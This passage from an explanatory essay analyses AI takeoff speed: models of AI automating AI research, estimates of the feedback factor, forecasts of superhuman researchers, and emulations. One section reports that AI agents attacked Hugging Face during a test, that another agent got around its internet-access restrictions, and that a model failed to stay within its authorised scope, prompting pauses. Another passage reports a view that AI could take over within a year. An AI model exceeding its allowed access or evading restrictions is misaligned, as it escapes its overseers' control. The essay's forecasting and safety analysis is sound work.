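Tom Davidson built an early formal model of this process for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2023. It starts with estimates of the computing power an AI would need to do a fifth of cognitive work and to do all of it. It then projects spending, hardware and software, including how AI that can do part of the research speeds up the rest. Davidson's median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from a fifth of cognitive work to all of it. The result depends most on the gap in computing power between those two points. It also depends on how much the tasks AI can't do slow everything else down, as a review on Astral Codex Ten explains.

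Davidson's three-year estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because he made it before coding agents existed. In later work for the research organisation Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson examined whether better software alone could drive an acceleration, without more hardware. They relied mainly on evidence of how much software had improved as research grew. They concluded that, once AI automates AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and speed up progress significantly. Unlike Eth's worry in 2017, this argument doesn't need AI to jump past human level.

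The conclusion depends on whether *r* is above 1 and whether AI researchers can make do with the computers they already have. If every new idea needs a large experiment to test it, a million extra researchers will mostly be waiting for computing time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an attempt to measure how well labour can replace computing power in AI research, but its findings were inconclusive.

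Their own calculation uses data from the period when people and AI were already working together. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which makes *r* equal to 1. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch index, so the loop sustains itself only if a gain of 4.5 points at least doubles research effort. Each point would have to increase research effort by about 15 per cent.

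Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each point adds to productivity by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies found no clear benefit from AI at the start of that period, but by 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Claude. That is a gain of 9 per cent per point, compounded. They conclude that the feedback loops "are not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops seem to be strengthening.

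Even below the threshold, AI could in the long run make software progress more than twice as fast, if nothing else changed. On these figures, each doubling of software efficiency leads to about 0.56 of a further doubling. Adding up the successive gains, as with Yudkowsky's reactor, gives 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 doublings in total. METR's estimate of a near-doubling at Anthropic therefore does not prove that a runaway has begun.

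Modest changes to the inputs can reverse the conclusion:

| Change to the calculation | Needed per index point | Observed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Productivity rose 1.4 times, not fourfold | 15% | 2% |
| Software efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |

Both alternative figures come from studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The figure of 1.4 is the bottom of the range in a METR survey of technical workers. If it is right, the loop would have to be about seven times stronger to sustain itself. Naam separately estimates that it would need to be five to ten times stronger. The tenfold figure is a 2026 estimate of progress across all AI software. If that is right, the loop would already sustain itself. That row probably overstates the case for acceleration, because research effort may now also be growing faster. OpenAI reported that the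 share of its research computing that runs coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

The most uncertain input is how much a more capable model adds to research. In a note METR (2026) published on the paper, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Measuring this input reliably would do more to settle how fast AI may move than another year of smooth benchmark scores.

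### Better at research, or better at everything

AI that improved quickly at AI research might not improve quickly at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI finds ever better algorithms but gains little of the ability needed for most other work. AI might improve quickly at mathematics and programming but slowly at medicine or management.

*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* gives a reason to expect this. Getting good at most things takes practice, and AI companies don't have the data their models would need to practise them, in most cases because the data don't exist. Simulations wouldn't help much, because an automated researcher can't judge success at a task it doesn't yet understand. On this view, even a laboratory of brilliant automated researchers would have to put its systems to work in hospitals, courts and factories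 and wait for the results.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, draws the opposite lesson from mathematics. In a passage quoted in noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he recalls that a 2023 model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, while a 2026 one solved a famous open problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research resembles this sort of mathematics, because persistence can turn up many improvements that people have missed.

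The two arguments are compatible, since Patel could be right about AI research while a lack of practice still holds AI back in other fields. The weak point in the argument from practice is that AI researchers might discover a way for AI to learn from far less experience. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that searches for higher benchmark scores and finds an algorithm that lets models keep learning while they work. Acceleration that began in AI research could then spread to other fields.

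### Forecasts of 2027 and 2050

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, moved its forecasts to earlier dates after METR's report. Its forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher, able to take over AI research, will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. Thezvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, previously expected the superhuman researcher in about 2030.

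The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and got a very different answer. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050. A group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, said 2047.

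| | AI Futures Project | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| What must arrive | AI that can automate all white-collar work | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Forecast | 35 to 65% before 2028 | Median 2050 for experts, if before 2100 |
| Date of forecast | November 2026 | April to May 2026 |

The definitions aren't identical, but they are too similar to explain a gap of more than twenty years. Sarma and colleagues found that differences in definition explain some of the disagreement among forecasts generally, but that people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. The two groups here also had different data, since the panel answered months before METR's report.

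The AI Futures forecasts rely heavily on that report, so they add little independent support to its findings. Most of the report's key evidence is secret, and the forecasts could be right for reasons that outsiders can't see. The blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline.

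Paul Christiano's change of emphasis is more striking, because he had defended a slow takeoff since 2018. According to thezvi, he now expects very rapid progress soon, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and has called for a pause. This view doesn't require a sudden jump in AI ability, but a takeover so soon would refute his old prediction that world output would first double over four years.

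### What the warning has been used for

The case for gradual progress depends partly on how people use the time it gives them. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI said it would pause other training and use of its most capable models with tools. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Anthropic was preparing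 to go public at the time. OpenAI had released a successor, Astra 6.2, by late November, according to thezvi in *AI #196*.

These pauses lasted weeks or months and followed visible failures. They are some evidence that gradual progress is valuable, since the systems that failed were still weak enough for their developers to stop. They are weaker evidence that warnings lead to lasting restraint, because METR found Anthropic's progress accelerating in the same months that Amodei asked the industry to slow down.

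Outsiders have also had time to gain some access to the laboratories. Anthropic gave METR access to unreleased models' scores, and OpenAI decided to allow some form of embedded evaluator, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. OpenAI has also proposed that companies publish how well their base models predict text, as a shared measure for pacing development. These arrangements would have been difficult to set up during a takeoff of a few days.

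Gradual progress can make a warning harder to recognise, however. Anthropic has a safety threshold for AI that doubles its pace of progress. When the best estimate of the speedup is about twofold, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, reasonable people can disagree about whether a company has crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, later said that Anthropic seemed to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A sudden tenfold increase would have been easier to recognise, but would have left less time to respond.

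### Emulations as AI researchers

Emulations of skilled researchers could create the same kind of loop by working on emulation software, as Shulman described in 2008. The threshold is the same as for AI. Starting at human level doesn't affect *r*, which depends on how much waste the first emulation contains and how hard that waste is to remove.

Emulations could also do AI research. A good copy would have its donor's judgement about which experiments are worth running, which is where current AI is weakest, but it wouldn't add any computers to run them on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If, as they assume, an input's share of the cost reflects its contribution, ten times as many researchers would raise research effort by a factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.2, and a hundred times as many would raise it by a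 factor of about 4.6. The gain would be smaller if the emulations, at 20,000 chips each, ran on chips that the laboratory would otherwise have used for experiments.

Better AI algorithms wouldn't by themselves make emulations cheaper or more intelligent, so emulations working on AI wouldn't create a feedback loop among themselves. A loop would start once the AI they were building could do research too. The emulations' work would make this happen sooner, but from then on the AI would improve at a rate set by its own returns to research.
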